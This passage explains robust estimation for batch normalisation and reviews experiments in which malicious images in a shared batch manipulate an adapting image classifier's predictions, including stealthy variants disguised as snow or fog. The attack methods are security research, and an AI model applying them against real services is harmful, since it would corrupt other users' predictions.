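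The Gaussian-scaled MAD of the same values is 1.38, so the benign 1 becomes 0.49. The next table shows the results as the 40 malicious values grow. "Contrast" is the output for a benign 1 minus the output for a benign −1, which is 2 without an attack.

| Malicious value | Mean and standard deviation: benign 1 (contrast) | Median and mean squared deviation: benign 1 (contrast) | Median and MAD: benign 1 (contrast) |
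|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (0.91) | 0.30 (0.87) | 0.49 (1.45) |
| 20 | −0.37 (0.25) | 0.08 (0.23) | 0.49 (1.45) |
| 100 | −0.47 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.49 (1.45) |

With the median and mean squared deviation, the outputs for all benign images approach 0, whereas they approach −0.5 in ordinary batch normalisation. Later layers receive roughly the channel's usual central value, which is less misleading than a shifted one. However, the benign images are still indistinguishable to those layers, and the contrast between them is slightly lower than with the mean because $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma$. With the MAD, it makes no difference whether the malicious values are 5 or 100.

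A single malicious value is enough to inflate $\rho$. If one value out of 200 is 100 and the rest are benign, the median moves by less than 0.01, but $\rho$ rises to about 7.1 and the benign outputs shrink to about a seventh of their proper size. An attacker can also inflate the scale without moving the median. With 20 malicious values at 5 and 20 at −5, the mean and median are both 0, so MedBN gives exactly the same outputs as ordinary batch normalisation. A benign value of 1 becomes 0.42, whereas scaling by the MAD would make it 0.76.

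The same gap appears in the attacker's gradient. A small change to a value that isn't the middle one leaves the median where it is, so of the factor $1+z_tz_i$ in ordinary batch normalisation only the product remains in MedBN, with $z_t$ and $z_i$ now computed from $\eta$ and $\rho$:

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{z_tz_i}{m\rho}.$$

With a median absolute deviation (MAD), even this term disappears for almost every value. A gradient-based attack may then fail to find a damaging set of inputs, even if one exists, because it has no gradient to follow.

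These comparisons hold the malicious values fixed, but in a whole network those values depend on the earlier layers. Park and colleagues found that malicious images disturbed both the centre and the scale in the deeper layers of an image classifier less with MedBN than with ordinary batch normalisation. A more robust centre in early layers may therefore help protect the scale in later ones, although $\rho$ has no protection of its own.

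### When a robust scale falls to zero

Martin and Zamar (1986), in *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale*, distinguish outliers, which drive a scale estimate up towards infinity, from inliers near the centre, which drive it down towards zero. They define the breakdown point as the smaller of the two contamination fractions needed to cause these failures. For Gaussian data with a contamination fraction ε of up to 0.35, they found that the scaled MAD is very close to the best estimate in a broad class when errors in both directions count.

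Inliers affect the MAD more than the standard deviation. Setting the 40 malicious values to the benign centre lowers the standard deviation by 11% and the MAD by 28%. Dividing by the smaller MAD raises a benign value that would have normalised to 1 to 1.38.

The MAD is zero if more than half of the values are identical, because the median then equals the repeated value and most distances from it are zero. The layer's small constant $c$ prevents division by zero, but with the common setting of 0.00001, a value 1 above the median becomes about 316. The mean squared deviation is positive unless all the values are identical, since every value that differs from the median adds to it.

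An attacker can reduce the MAD to zero with few inputs if many benign values are already equal. Davies and Gather give the breakdown point of the MAD as 1/2 minus the largest share of the data at any single value, or zero if that is negative. For example, if 40% of a channel's values are zero, changing another 10% to zero is enough. If 60% are zero, the MAD is zero without any attack.

Channels with the same value at many positions are common after ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the risk is greatest in networks that normalise after ReLU. Most image networks normalise before it, when values rarely coincide exactly, but blank borders or plain backgrounds can still produce such channels.

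Davies and Gather propose a repair that widens an interval around the median until it contains the repeated value and half of the remaining data. With 60% zeros, the interval contains 80% of all values, so the scale stays positive. When 40% of the values coincide, the repair raises the breakdown point from 0.1 to 0.3, which is about the highest possible for any scale estimate that stretches in proportion to the data.

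### Skewed activations

The mean and median estimate the same centre only if the benign values are symmetric, which Loh explicitly assumes when deriving the Gaussian bias. Many features are not symmetric. For example, a channel that responds to a rare pattern may be near zero for most images and large for a few.

The effect can be large for data with a long right tail. An exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1 has a median of 0.693, so subtracting the median instead of the mean shifts every output by about 0.31 standard deviations. This is almost as far as an attacker who controls a fifth of the batch could move the median of Gaussian data. More data does not reduce the error from using the median. The Gaussian-scaled MAD also underestimates the standard deviation, giving 0.71 instead of 1, which makes the differences between outputs 40% too large.

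Park and colleagues insert the median into networks trained with means, without retraining, so each channel's learned scale and shift are still fitted to values centred on a mean. A network trained with medians could, in principle, adapt its weights to them. Although the MAD defended well, Park and colleagues rejected it because it raised the error on unattacked ImageNet-C images too much, from 66.62% with ordinary batch normalisation to 85.08%. Part of that increase may come from their formula for the MAD, which omits the factor of 1.4826 and so makes a layer's outputs 48% too large even on clean Gaussian data.

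## Robust estimation when a layer has many channels

MedBN takes a separate median in each channel, and the bounds derived so far apply to one channel at a time. The next layer adds the channels together, so the combined shift of their centres also matters. The values of $d$ channels at one position of one image form a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the normalisation layer has to estimate the centre of all such points in the batch. An estimate of that centre can have a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible, and still be badly wrong when the attacker controls far less than half of the data.

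### How small errors add up

Suppose a layer has 512 channels whose benign values are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the attacker supplies a fifth of the vectors. In each channel, the attacker can move the median by up to 0.319. Doing this in every channel moves the estimated centre, by Pythagoras' theorem, a distance of

$$\sqrt{512\times 0.319^2}=0.319\,\sqrt{512}\approx 7.2.$$

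The same attack causes an error of 2.6 in a layer with 64 channels and 14.4 in one with 2,048. The breakdown point is 1/2 in all three layers, because the vector of medians can go to infinity only if at least one channel's median does.

As in a single channel, malicious values of 0.5 are enough for this. A vector with 0.5 in every channel has a length of 11.3, whereas a typical benign vector has a length of $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6, because its many small deviations add up. The malicious vectors are therefore closer to the centre than typical benign ones. But they all lie in the same direction, and along that direction they are 11.3 standard deviations from the centre, whereas benign vectors rarely exceed 3. The same attack moves the mean by only 2.3.

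A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small error in principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Roy, Basu and Ghosh (2023), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis using Density Power Divergence*, note that robust versions of PCA with a breakdown point of 1/2 sometimes have a large bias at much lower levels of contamination.

### Three medians for vectors

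The coordinate-wise median, which MedBN uses, takes the median of each channel separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it, including data on the boundary itself.

The table compares them for 512 channels and ε = 0.2, assuming a large sample of independent Gaussian benign values. The last column gives the error when every malicious vector has 0.5 in all channels.

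| Estimate | Breakdown point | Growth of error with $d$ | Worst error | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | No limit | No limit | 2.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | $\sqrt d$ | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | $\sqrt d$ | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Tukey's median | 1/3 | None | 0.67 or less | 0.67 or less |

Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022) collect the general results in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*. With $n$ vectors, the squared error of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians is of order $d/n+d\varepsilon^2$, and that of Tukey's median is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is error caused by the attacker, which more data does not reduce.

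#### The geometric median

At the geometric median, the vectors pull equally in all directions. Each pulls with a force of 1, however far away it is, so a distant outlier has no more influence than a near one. In an appendix, Park and colleagues use this median to extend their theorem to vectors. They print the result as an equality, but it can only be an upper bound, because malicious vectors placed exactly on the benign median would not move it at all. With $m$ malicious vectors out of $n$, where $m<n/2$, it should read

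$$s\le\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-\dfrac{m^2}{(n-m)^2}}},$$

where $s$ is the distance the median moves and $R$ is the distance from the benign median to the furthest benign vector.

To prove the bound, suppose the median has moved a distance $s > R$. All the benign vectors lie within $R$ of the old median, so each pulls the new median back towards the old one with a force of at least $\sqrt{1-R^2/s^2}$. The malicious vectors can pull the other way with a total force of at most $m$. The forces must balance at the new median, so $(n-m)\sqrt{1-R^2/s^2}\le m$, which rearranges to the bound.

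At ε = 0.2 the denominator is 0.97, so the bound is only slightly larger than the distance $R$. This distance grows with the number of channels because a vector's squared length is a sum over channels. For 160 benign vectors in 512 channels, $R$ is about 24 and the bound is about 25.

The actual shift is smaller, but it grows at the same rate. In a large Gaussian sample with many channels, benign vectors pull a point at distance $s$ back towards their centre with an average force of about $s/\sqrt{d+s^2}$. The malicious vectors can exert a force of at most $\varepsilon$, so the forces balance when $(1-\varepsilon)\,s/\sqrt{d+s^2}=\varepsilon$. This gives $s=\varepsilon\sqrt{d/(1-2\varepsilon)}$, or 5.8 in the example.

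Park and colleagues decided against the geometric median because computing it requires an optimisation in every layer. Another drawback for normalisation is that channels with large values dominate the distances, so a layer would have to put its channels on a common scale before using the geometric median to centre them.

#### Tukey's median

Tukey's median avoids the factor of $\sqrt d$ because it looks at every direction, not only along the channels. In a large sample, the true centre has a depth of at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, since half of the benign vectors lie on each side of any boundary through it. Now take a point at distance $s$ from the centre and a boundary through it that faces the centre. The far side contains a share $1-\Phi(s)$ of the benign vectors and at most all of the malicious ones. Tukey's median is at least as deep as the true centre, so its distance must satisfy

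$$\Phi(s)\le\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.75 and $s$ is at most 0.67, regardless of the number of channels. At ε = 1/3, the right-hand side reaches 1, so the inequality no longer limits $s$.

Liu, Luo and Zuo (2018), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, prove that this median's breakdown point tends to 1/3 as the sample grows. They assume only a weak form of symmetry and that every flat surface through the centre has zero probability.

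This limit is for a fixed number of channels. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, derive the exact value for finite samples and show that it tends to fall as the dimension rises. If no more than $d$ of the $n$ benign vectors lie on one flat surface, the breakdown point is between

$$\frac{\lceil n/d\rceil}{n+\lceil n/d\rceil}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\lfloor (n-d+3)/2\rfloor}{n+\lfloor (n-d+3)/2\rfloor},$$

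where the brackets round up in the first formula and down in the second. With 160 benign vectors and two channels, both formulas give 1/3. With 128 channels they give 0.012 and 0.096, so 17 malicious vectors are always enough and two may be. With 160 channels both give 1/161, and a single malicious vector is enough, just as it is for the mean.

Tukey's median is also impractical to compute for more than a few channels, so Bateni and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. In one small test on 100 three-dimensional vectors, the median's error grew sharply once the contamination fraction passed 1/3.

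### When the next layer adds the errors in one direction

An error of 7.2 across all channels may do no more harm than an error of 0.319 in one channel, depending on the next layer's weights. That layer multiplies each channel by a weight and sums the results. Suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1, so that the sum has a standard deviation of 1 on benign data. If all the weights have the same size and their signs match the signs of the errors, the sum shifts by 7.2 standard deviations. If the signs match only by chance, most of the errors cancel and the typical shift is 0.32 standard deviations.

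A layer computes many such sums, and an attacker cannot align the error with all of their weight vectors at once. If there are 512 sums and their weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the squares of the shifts always add up to about 52, which is 7.2 squared. The attacker can shift one sum by 7.2, every sum by 0.32, or something in between.

The next normalisation may undo part of a shift, but the final classifier is more vulnerable because usually no normalisation follows the weighted sums that produce the class scores. An attacker who shifts the features along the difference between two classes' weights raises one class's score relative to the other's for every image in the batch. Real images may be unable to produce the best vector for this attack, so 7.2 is an upper limit for this example.

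### Finding the direction of the attack

The attack in the example is barely detectable in any one channel, because the malicious values of 0.5 only change the channel's variance from 1 to 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.84. Along the direction of the attack, however, the gap is 11.3 and the variance is 0.8 + 0.16 × 128 = 21.3.

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues published a filtering method that uses this difference. It computes the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every channel and the covariance of every pair, and compares it with the matrix expected from benign data. It then finds the direction with the most excess variance and removes or down-weights the vectors most extreme along it. The method repeats these steps until no direction has much excess variance. In the example, the first pass would find the malicious vectors at 11.3 and nearly all the benign ones between −3 and 3.

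Filtering works because an attacker cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. In the direction of the attack, a gap of $g$ moves the mean by $\varepsilon g$ and adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)g^2$ to the variance. If the benign variance is 1 in every direction and $v$ is the largest variance left after filtering, then

$$(\varepsilon g)^2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\bigl(v-(1-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

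If the filter stops at $v=1.3$ and malicious vectors still make up a fifth of the data, the remaining shift is at most 0.35, whether the layer has five channels or 512. This bound does not include the error from benign vectors that the filter removes by mistake.

#### Spectral dimension reduction

Lai, Rao and Vempala proposed a related method in 2016, which splits the space into directions that look clean and directions that do not. Bateni and colleagues developed it into an estimator that works as follows:

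1. Compute the geometric median of all the vectors as a rough centre, and set aside any vector further from it than a threshold times $\sqrt d$.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the rest, and subtract the covariance that benign vectors are known to have.
3. Rank the directions by excess variance. For the 63% with the least excess, accept the ordinary mean as the final estimate.
4. Project all the original vectors onto the other 37% of directions and repeat. When only one direction is left, take the median.

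Each round keeps $1/e$ of the dimensions, the share that minimises the paper's bound on the error. Starting from 512 channels, the dimension falls to 189, 70, 26, 10, 4, 2 and 1. In the example, the first step does not remove the malicious vectors, because they are close to the centre. Their direction has by far the most excess variance, so every round keeps it until it is the only one left. The median along that direction is off by 0.319, which is nearly the whole error in a large sample. The coordinate-wise median has an error of 7.2.

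Bateni and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this reasoning. They used 60 dimensions and clustered the malicious vectors around a point 15 standard deviations from the centre. For contamination fractions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the error settled at 0.18, 0.36, 0.62 and 1.06 as the sample grew. The worst errors of a median in a single channel are 0.14, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.97, so the other 59 dimensions added little. In a harder test with ten vectors per dimension, they replaced the fifth of the vectors most aligned with the direction of least variance. The error of their estimator stayed level as the dimension rose, while the errors of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians increased.

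#### Assumptions, guarantee and cost

The guarantee covers an attacker who sees all the data and chooses which benign vectors to replace. It requires the benign vectors to be independent, with tails about as light as a Gaussian's, and the operator to know their covariance. The operator must also set an upper limit below 1/2 on the contamination fraction, but does not need to know its exact value. (In the simulations, the authors did supply the exact value.) Scaled so that the largest benign variance in any direction is 1, the squared error is then of order

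$$\left(\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n}+\varepsilon^2\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)\log d.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It equals $d$ if all directions vary equally, and is smaller if a few dominate. The authors suspect that the factor $\log d$ comes from their proof rather than the method. They give the attacker's part of the squared error as $\varepsilon^2\log d$ for Lai and colleagues' method and $\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for the filter.

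The order of growth omits a constant, which is large here. The paper also gives a version of the guarantee with explicit numbers, but for 512 channels and 51,200 vectors, a fifth of them malicious, its upper bound on the error is more than 400. A coordinate-wise median has a worst-case error of 7.2, so the case for the newer estimator at this size depends on the simulations and on how the error grows, not on the guarantee.

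The method is fast for its kind, with a running time of order $d^3+nd^2$ for $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions. On a laptop, it took about 26 seconds to process 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions. For 51,200 vectors and 512 channels, $nd^2$ is about 13 billion, whereas computing 512 separate means takes about 26 million additions. A network would have to run the method in every normalisation layer for every batch.

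### What a batch of images can support

The theory needs many independent vectors, and a batch may not provide them. Park and colleagues tested batches of 16 to 200 images. A layer with 16 × 16 positions turns 200 images into 51,200 vectors, but vectors from neighbouring positions are similar, and an attacker who controls an image controls all 256 of its vectors.

A filter's safe threshold depends on how many of the vectors are independent. For 51,200 independent vectors in 512 channels, the largest variance in any direction of a clean sample is about $(1+\sqrt{512/51{,}200})^2=1.21$, so a filter can safely use a threshold of 1.3. If each image counts as only one independent vector, the same formula with $n=200$ gives 6.8, and a filter with a threshold of 1.3 would discard benign images even without an attack. Raising the threshold to 6.8 would let the attacker shift the mean by up to about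 1.3, in addition to its ordinary sampling error of 1.6. A real layer falls somewhere between these two cases.

Lecué and Lerasle measure how many outliers an estimator can tolerate before its accuracy starts to fall. By this measure, their estimator tolerates a number of outliers proportional to $d$ when estimating a vector of $d$ unknowns. Up to that number, the effect of the attack is small compared with the sampling error, but the estimate can still be poor if the sampling error is large.

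In one test by Bateni and colleagues, their estimator stayed close to the mean of the benign vectors even with a sample of only 100. The malicious vectors in that test had means drawn between 0 and 3 in each coordinate, so their distance from the benign vectors grew with the number of dimensions. Malicious vectors closer to the centre would be harder to detect.

The benign covariance is a more basic problem, because operators recompute statistics at test time when the data have changed. If fog triples the benign variance in some direction, a filter that relies on the training covariance may treat ordinary foggy images as malicious. Bateni and colleagues show that a relative error of $\gamma$ in the assumed covariance adds a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\gamma}$ to the error, up to the factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$. If $\gamma$ does not shrink as more data arrive, the error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$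 instead of ε. At ε = 0.04, for example, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.2, five times as large as ε.

Benign activations are often not Gaussian. In a trained classifier, images of the same class tend to have similar features, so a class that supplies a tenth of the batch can form its own cluster. This cluster adds variance in one direction, as an attack does, so a filter could remove the whole class. With medians, the error from skewed channels adds up even without an attacker. For exponential values, an error of 0.31 standard deviations per channel becomes about 7 over 512 channels.

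### Whitening layers

Ordinary batch normalisation needs only a centre and a scale for each channel. A whitening layer also removes the correlations between channels. It subtracts the mean vector and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which gives every direction a variance of 1. Using the covariance matrix exposes the layer to attacks that barely affect the scales of individual channels. In the example above, the variance of each channel changes only from 1 to 0.84, but the variance along the direction of the attack rises to 21.3. Whitening with that covariance shrinks the differences between benign images in this direction to 22% of their proper size.

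A robust covariance would prevent this, but there is a limit to how robust it can be. Many estimators are affine-equivariant, which means that if someone stretches, rotates or skews the data, the estimate changes in exactly the same way. Suppose that no more than $d$ of the $n$ vectors lie on one flat surface. The breakdown point of any such estimator is then at most

$$\frac{\lfloor (n-d+1)/2\rfloor}{n}.$$

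To see why, we can choose $d$ of the vectors and stretch the space by a huge factor away from the flat surface that passes through them. This leaves those $d$ vectors where they are and moves the rest far away. We then build a mixed dataset in which half of the other vectors have moved and half have not. This dataset could be the original data after an attacker moved half of them away, or the stretched data after an attacker moved the other half back. The correct covariances in the two cases are arbitrarily far apart, so the estimator must be arbitrarily wrong in at least one of them. The same argument explains why the breakdown point of a scale estimate is at most about 0.3 when 40% of a channel's values coincide.

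For 200 independent vectors and 128 channels, the limit is 0.18. It falls to zero once there are at least as many channels as vectors. The last stage of ResNet-50 has layers with 2,048 channels and 7 × 7 positions, so a batch of 16 images gives only 784 vectors per layer, and no affine-equivariant estimate offers any protection. A batch of 200 images gives 9,800 vectors, which raises the limit to 0.40.

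Many estimators do worse than the limit. *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2010) lists six kinds whose breakdown points are at most $1/d$, or 0.2% for 512 channels. Several of these detect outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the centre relative to the spread in each direction. When there are about as many dimensions as vectors, noise alone puts benign vectors far from the centre, while malicious vectors that share a direction can be much closer. According to the paper, such methods can perform worse than ordinary PCA because they remove the wrong vectors. Another well-known method finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains half of the data. It has no unique answer in this setting because infinitely many flat ellipsoids contain half of the data and have zero volume.

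Xu and colleagues' method alternates between running PCA and randomly removing vectors, then uses a robust one-dimensional variance to choose among the results. It has a breakdown point of 1/2 even when there are about as many dimensions as vectors. However, it assumes that a few strong directions stand out from Gaussian noise and recovers only those, whereas whitening requires the variance in every direction. Roy and colleagues' estimator has a guaranteed breakdown point that does not depend on the dimension, but it assumes that the benign data follow an elliptical distribution of known shape, such as a Gaussian.

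A whitening layer can get around the limit by giving up equivariance across the whole layer. One way is to whiten small groups of channels separately, which leaves correlations between groups. With 200 vectors and groups of 16 channels, the limit within each group is 0.46. Another way is to assume that the channels are uncorrelated. For this case, Bateni and colleagues suggest building the covariance from a robust variance for each channel, which makes whitening the same as ordinary normalisation with robust scales.

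## Experiments in which the attacker sees the whole batch

In the theory so far, the attacker chooses activations directly, but a real attacker can only choose pixels. Wu and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether malicious images can do the same kind of damage. Their experiments, which used a method they called the Distribution Invading Attack, gave the attacker nearly every advantage.

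The attacker has a copy of the network as it is just before it adapts to the batch. They can read the benign images in the batch but not change them. An insider at the company that runs the service might be in this position. The attacker also supplies a few images, which can be any valid images. The attacker can't see the training data and, in most of the experiments, doesn't know which adaptation method the operator uses. The victim's image reaches the network unaltered.

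Wu and colleagues gave this attacker one of three aims: to make the network assign a chosen label to one benign image, to raise the error on all benign images, or to impose the chosen label on one image while preserving the predictions on the other benign images. For the last two, the attacker also uses the benign images' correct labels, a further advantage.

### One optimisation inside another

The attacker wants malicious images that produce the chosen label after the network has adapted, but the adaptation itself depends on those images. The network recomputes its statistics from the batch, and most adaptation methods then adjust the learned scales and shifts to reduce a loss of their own. Let $X$ be the whole batch, $X_{\text{mal}}$ the malicious images in it, $x_t$ the target, $y'$ the chosen label and $\theta$ the learned scales and shifts. The attacker's problem is

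$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \text{loss}\bigl(x_t,y';\,\mu(X),\sigma(X),\theta^*\bigr),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}_{\text{adapt}}\bigl(X;\,\mu(X),\sigma(X),\theta\bigr).$$

The first loss is low when the network labels $x_t$ as $y'$. The second does not use correct labels. In TENT, for example, it is low when the network's predictions are confident.

Solving the inner problem exactly for every candidate set of images would be slow. The usual adaptation methods take only a single gradient step per batch, so the attacker can replace the inner minimisation with that step. Wu and colleagues left out even that step and treated $\theta^*$ as equal to the current $\theta$, because one short step changes the parameters very little. The statistics need no inner optimisation, since the network computes them as it processes the batch.

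Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent on the remaining problem. In each of 500 steps, they moved the malicious pixels by 1/255 of the brightness range, enough in total for a pixel to cross the whole range.

To check the shortcut, they also ran the attack with the adaptation step included. Success rates differed by at most 2.6 percentage points across 45 comparisons, and the full version took about ten times as long. A different optimiser, the Greedy Model Space Attack, also gave nearly identical results on small images.

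### Imposing a label on one image

The experiments used three benchmarks: ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The two CIFAR benchmarks contain 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, with the same fifteen kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. All the images had medium corruption, at level 3 of 5. A 26-layer ResNet classified the CIFAR images and ResNet-50 classified the ImageNet-C images, both in batches of 200.

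For each batch, Wu and colleagues picked a benign image and a wrong label at random and made one attempt to get the network to assign that label to the image. They made 750 attacks on each small-image benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produced the chosen label. One of the six adaptation methods only recomputes the statistics. The other five, TENT and four methods that train on the network's own predictions, also update the learned scales and shifts.

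| Benchmark | Malicious images in 200 | Statistics alone | Five methods that also update parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (ε = 0.05) | 25.87% | 23.20–25.33% |
| | 20 (ε = 0.1) | 55.47% | 45.73–49.47% |
| | 40 (ε = 0.2) | 92.80% | 82.93–86.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (ε = 0.05) | 46.80% | 26.13–32.13% |
| | 20 (ε = 0.1) | 93.73% | 71.60–87.33% |
| | 40 (ε = 0.2) | 100% | 99.87–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (ε = 0.025) | 80.80% | 57.87–75.73% |
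| | 10 (ε = 0.05) | 99.47% | 92.80–98.67% |
| | 20 (ε = 0.1) | 100% | 100% |

Almost none of this success is due to chance, because the network misclassified only 10.73% of CIFAR-10-C images without an attack, and a randomly chosen wrong label would therefore match its prediction only about 1% of the time. The paper's headline figure of over 92% for ImageNet-C with 5% malicious images is for the most resistant of the six methods. The success rate came close to 100% with 16 malicious images on ImageNet-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 64 on CIFAR-10-C.

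The benchmarks on which the network makes more errors were easier to attack. The same pattern appears within ImageNet-C. With five malicious images and statistics alone, the attack succeeded on 48% of targets with altered brightness, the corruption that the network handles best, and on all targets with defocus blur. Success also rose with the severity of the corruption. This fits the idea that an image near a class boundary needs only a small shift. But the three benchmarks also differ in image size, number of classes and network, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters.

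Wu and colleagues also attacked two other networks on the small images. On CIFAR-10-C, raising the contamination fraction from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the attack's success rate from 41.73% to 79.07% against VGG-19, an older design with 16 batch normalisation layers, and from 16.27% to 93.73% against a Wide ResNet with 25. On CIFAR-100-C, with statistics alone, the 26-layer ResNet was the easiest of the three networks to attack at both fractions. AugMix and DeepAugment, two schemes that train on more heavily altered images, made ResNet-50 slightly more robust. With five malicious images, they lowered the success rate on ImageNet-C from 80.80% to 72.53% and 67.20% respectively, but with ten it was still at least 96%.

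Batch size mattered less than the contamination fraction, as the formula for the contaminated mean suggests. Wu and colleagues kept the fraction at 0.1 and varied the batch from 10 to 200 images. With statistics alone, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C it stayed at practically 100%, even with a single malicious image in a batch of ten. On CIFAR-100-C the rate fell from 93.73% in batches of 200 to 75.25% in batches of ten.

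### Raising the error on every benign image

The indiscriminate attack also works better on ImageNet-C. The next table gives the increase in error on benign images, in percentage points, when the network recomputes only its statistics.

| Benchmark | Error without attack | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10.73% | – | 4.96 | 9.37 | 17.29 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 34.52% | – | 7.22 | 13.44 | 23.89 |
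| ImageNet-C | 47.79% | 9.45 | 19.21 | 31.24 | – |

(The increases for CIFAR-100-C are less certain. Subtracting them from the errors under attack gives an unattacked error that varies between 34.5% and 38.6%, which is more than the small changes in the set of benign images should cause.)

In a batch of 200 ImageNet-C images, 20 malicious images cause about 56 extra errors among the other 180, or nearly three per malicious image. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images cause about 28 extra errors, or fewer than one per malicious image.

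The attack can also cancel the benefit of adapting. With stored statistics, the same ResNet-50 misclassified about 60% of these ImageNet-C images. Recomputing the statistics cut the error to 48%, but ten malicious images raised it to 67%, which is worse than not adapting. With five malicious images the error was 57%, still slightly better than not adapting.

### Imposing a label without disturbing the other predictions

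A targeted attack that needs 40 malicious images may cause so many other errors that the operator notices. To avoid this, the attacker minimises

$$\text{loss}(\text{target, chosen label})+\omega\times\text{loss}(\text{other benign images, correct labels}),$$

where a larger $\omega$ gives more weight to leaving the other images alone. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and $\omega=0.1$, Wu and colleagues kept the success rate above 75% while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two points. That is about three extra errors among 159 images, which an operator would struggle to tell from ordinary variation. The cost to the attacker depends on the network, and success against the Wide ResNet fell much more than against the other two.

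The result qualifies Nguyen and Nguyen's finding that the gradients for similar aims nearly always conflict. Even if the gradients conflict at almost every step, the final images can largely achieve both aims. Wu and colleagues also had an easier task, because they had one known target per batch instead of every image with a certain trigger.

### Small and natural-looking changes

Without a perturbation limit, the malicious images can look like coloured noise, and an operator who inspects the inputs could reject them. Wu and colleagues therefore tested limits on how far each pixel could move from an ordinary ImageNet-C image. With five malicious images, a limit of $r=32/255$ made little difference to the success rate. At $r=8/255$, where the changes are nearly invisible, the attack needed 32 malicious images to succeed almost every time, about twice as many as without a limit. Rejecting odd-looking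 images would therefore force the attacker to use more malicious images, but would not stop the attack.

The attacker can also hide the attack in artificial snow or fog. The attacker adds the snow or fog to clean photographs and optimises its pattern in the same way as the pixels in the main attack. For snow, the attacker adjusts the intensity and direction of many small flakes. The attacker then submits these images in a batch with benign images that have the same kind of corruption. With 20 malicious images and statistics alone, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with snow and 84% with fog, compared with 100% for unrestricted images.

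The weather figures are rough because the experiments used only 25 ImageNet-C batches per corruption. The 64% figure corresponds to 16 successes, with a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. Wu and colleagues judged from example images that people would find the malicious ones hard to spot, but did not report testing this with people.

### Which layers' statistics move

For each of ResNet-50's 53 batch normalisation layers, Wu and colleagues made separate histograms of the channel means and the channel variances, with and without the attack. They calculated the Wasserstein distance between the benign and attacked histograms, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one into the other, and divided it by the range of the benign histogram. The distance was small in most layers and rose sharply in the last few, peaking at layer 52. The variances moved further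 than the means relative to their range.

We would expect this pattern if small differences in early layers combine into larger ones later. But a histogram records how many channels have each value, not which channels. If the attack swapped the means of two channels, the histogram would stay the same even though the next layer would receive very different inputs. The small distances in early layers therefore don't prove that the attack left those statistics unchanged.

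A large shift in layer 52 also does not mean that the attack begins there, since changes in earlier layers may have caused it. One of the paper's defences uses stored statistics in the last layers, which tests more directly how much those layers matter.

### Statistics or updated weights

Malicious images can affect an adapting network by changing its normalisation statistics and by changing the gradient step that updates the learned scales and shifts. When the network recomputes its statistics but keeps its learned parameters fixed, the attack can work only through the means and variances. Such an attack still reached a 99.47% success rate on ImageNet-C with ten malicious images.

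In the main experiments, averaged over all corruptions, the targeted attack never succeeded more often against methods that also update the parameters than against those that update only the statistics, and it sometimes succeeded over 20 percentage points less often. There were small exceptions for single corruptions, such as snow, where the attack succeeded 68% of the time against TENT and 64% against statistics alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the generally lower success rates to the design of their attack, which exploits only the statistics. Their own check suggests that this is only part of the reason. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 80.80% of the time against statistics alone and 57.87% against Conjugate PL, one of the methods that train on the network's own predictions. When the attacker took the update into account, success against Conjugate PL rose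 only to 59.43%. Perhaps these methods make predictions more confident, and so harder to overturn.

Larger updates weakened the attack further, but only when there were few malicious images. With five malicious images, making the update step five times as long cut the attack's success rate against TENT from 75.73% to 52.00%, and taking five steps per batch cut it to 58.13%. With 20 malicious images, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against every method in both tests. The longer step also lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about four points on average.

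The results for ETA, a version of TENT that updates the parameters using only inputs with reliable predictions, also suggest that the attack works through the batch statistics. ETA leaves some inputs out of the update, but every input still contributes to the statistics. ETA was harder to attack than TENT on ImageNet-C, where attacks on it succeeded 41.33% of the time with five malicious images and 99.47% with 20. On the small images, it was easier to attack than TENT.

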